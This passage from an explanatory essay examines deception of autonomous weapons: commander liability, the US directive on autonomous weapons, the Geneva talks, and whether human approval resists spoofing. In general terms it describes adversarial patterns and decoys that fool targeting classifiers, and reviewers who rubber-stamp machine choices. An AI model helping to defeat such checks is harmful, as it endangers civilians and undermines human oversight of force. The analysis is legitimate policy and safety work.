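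A commander who launched the system in good faith before anyone knew of the disguises has a strong defence. International lawyers generally judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time. A Nuremberg tribunal applied this standard in 1948 when it acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully laying waste to northern Norway, because he had honestly believed the destruction was militarily necessary.

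The defence is much weaker for a commander who had read reports of disguised schools. That commander arguably knowingly accepted the risk of attacking a school, despite having alternatives such as requiring a person to approve each target or keeping the drones away from towns. One could reply that the deceiver still caused the error, and that the commander is no more to blame than a pilot whom the enemy fooled. The case for blaming the commander seems stronger where the alternatives were feasible, because the legal test is what the attacker could have done to check.

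Criminal guilt requires more than a breach of the duty to check a target. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and a genuine mistake about the target can exclude both. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for unlawful attacks on civilians. A commander who only accepted a known risk of deception would therefore be easier to convict under the tribunal's standard than under the statute. This difference contributes to the accountability gap that critics of autonomous weapons describe, in which civilians die and no individual is guilty of a crime.

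The deceiver could be guilty too. The court's statute covers people who commit a crime through another person, even if that other person is innocent. A deceiver might fit this description by disguising an occupied school so that an unwitting enemy commander would bomb it. No court appears to have tried such a case. Blaming the deceiver need not reduce the attacker's blame, since the deceiver's guilt doesn't make the attacker's checks any more adequate.

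### Weapons review and the American directive

Article 36 requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can rely on tests of a conventional shell for years. A classifier may behave differently after each retraining, or after the enemy changes its paint, so a single review before the weapon enters service gives less assurance.

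The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not necessarily require a person to approve each target. According to Breaking Defense, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

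The directive deals with deception more directly than one might expect:

- Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".
- Systems that use AI must be resilient against adversarial attacks and spoofing, and testers must confirm that engineers can reprogram them quickly on new data.
- A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break it off or ask an operator.
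- After the weapon enters service, its owners must watch for changes in its surroundings and data that could cause failures.

The directive also names decoys, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure. It calls for reducing the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and adds that this doesn't mean never engaging targets. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, so two weapons with very different error rates under deception could both meet the requirement.

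Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if the expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to fall outside what the officials approved. This rule is sensible but covers only modified weapons. An unmodified drone that meets an unforeseen pattern would fall under the monitoring rules, which don't automatically require the officials to review it again. If each retrained classifier needed two new approvals, the army might struggle to keep up with an enemy who repaints trucks every month.

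Some weapons that can be deceived need no senior review. The directive exempts a "fire and forget" missile as semi-autonomous if the procedures for using it make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when its seeker switches on, but a decoy beside the target could still draw the missile away. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming weapons are also exempt, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

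The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update it. According to Small Wars Journal, the Pentagon must then review it every year. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* confirms that the January 2023 version was still the latest when Trump gave the order. As of early December 2026, no new version appears to be public.

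Gallego fears that a rushed update could weaken testing and so make deliberate manipulation easier. The memorandum's stated aim of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment gives some reason for the concern, though faster approval could also help an army correct a classifier that the enemy has learned to fool. The Pentagon is also hurrying to set up a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

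There is also a dispute about what the directive should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets is itself a weapon system, even if a separate drone delivers the explosive. In June, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* described a House defence bill that would extend the directive to mission planning. The extension would matter for deception because false data can corrupt a target list long before any weapon takes off. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a Senate provision intended to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

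### The talks in Geneva

International negotiators have made less progress. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that they have not agreed on a definition of these weapons.

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "international instrument", and states will then decide whether it should be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final document.

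The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. Most participating governments replied that the drafters of that law did not have automated targeting decisions in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

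Some limits that the experts could choose are easier to defeat by deception than others. The Red Cross has proposed restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to places where no civilians are present. The first restriction depends on the classifier, so a deceiver can defeat it by making a school bus look like a tank. The second still protects civilians when the classifier is wrong, as long as commanders know where the civilians are.

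### Tighter limits or better machines

Supporters of tighter limits can point out that an enemy who deceives a weapon chooses its errors. A mistake that a weapon makes once in a thousand tests may happen every time, in every copy of the weapon, once an enemy learns how to cause it. A person would immediately see through some of these tricks, such as a pattern on a school that makes a classifier label it a depot. Requiring a person to approve each attack also makes someone clearly responsible for checking the target.

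Those who take the opposing view point out that people have a long record of being deceived. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, partly because a machine has no need to protect itself and can hold fire when unsure. It can also compare data from more sensors than a person can follow, and it doesn't get tired or angry. If a rule requires a human operator, the enemy can easily stop the weapon by jamming the link to that operator. But the result is a missed target, which is less harmful than an attack on civilians.

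The two sides partly disagree about how to measure resistance to deception. Suppose these are the chances that a trick leads to an attack on a harmless object:

| Who decides | Decoy | Optimised pattern | Deceiver's best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Person alone | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| Both must agree | At most 10% | At most 1% | At most 10% |

The machine rejects decoys better than people do, but a deceiver who knows this will use the pattern instead. A machine resists deception as well as people do only if its worst result, not just its average, matches theirs. Requiring the machine and a person to agree works better than relying on either alone, as long as the person really checks. If the reviewer approves whatever the machine proposes, the deceiver's best option returns to 40 per cent, and the experiments on human review suggest that this is a serious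 risk.

Future classifiers may greatly reduce the 40 per cent. Nobody has yet published a test in which an autonomous weapon and trained soldiers faced the same determined deceiver, so it is unproven that machines already match people or that they never will. Until such tests exist, the case for limits is strongest in towns, where an induced error is likely to kill civilians. It is weakest for a ship defending itself against missiles in open water, where the crew may die waiting for a person to decide and there are few civilians to hit by mistake.
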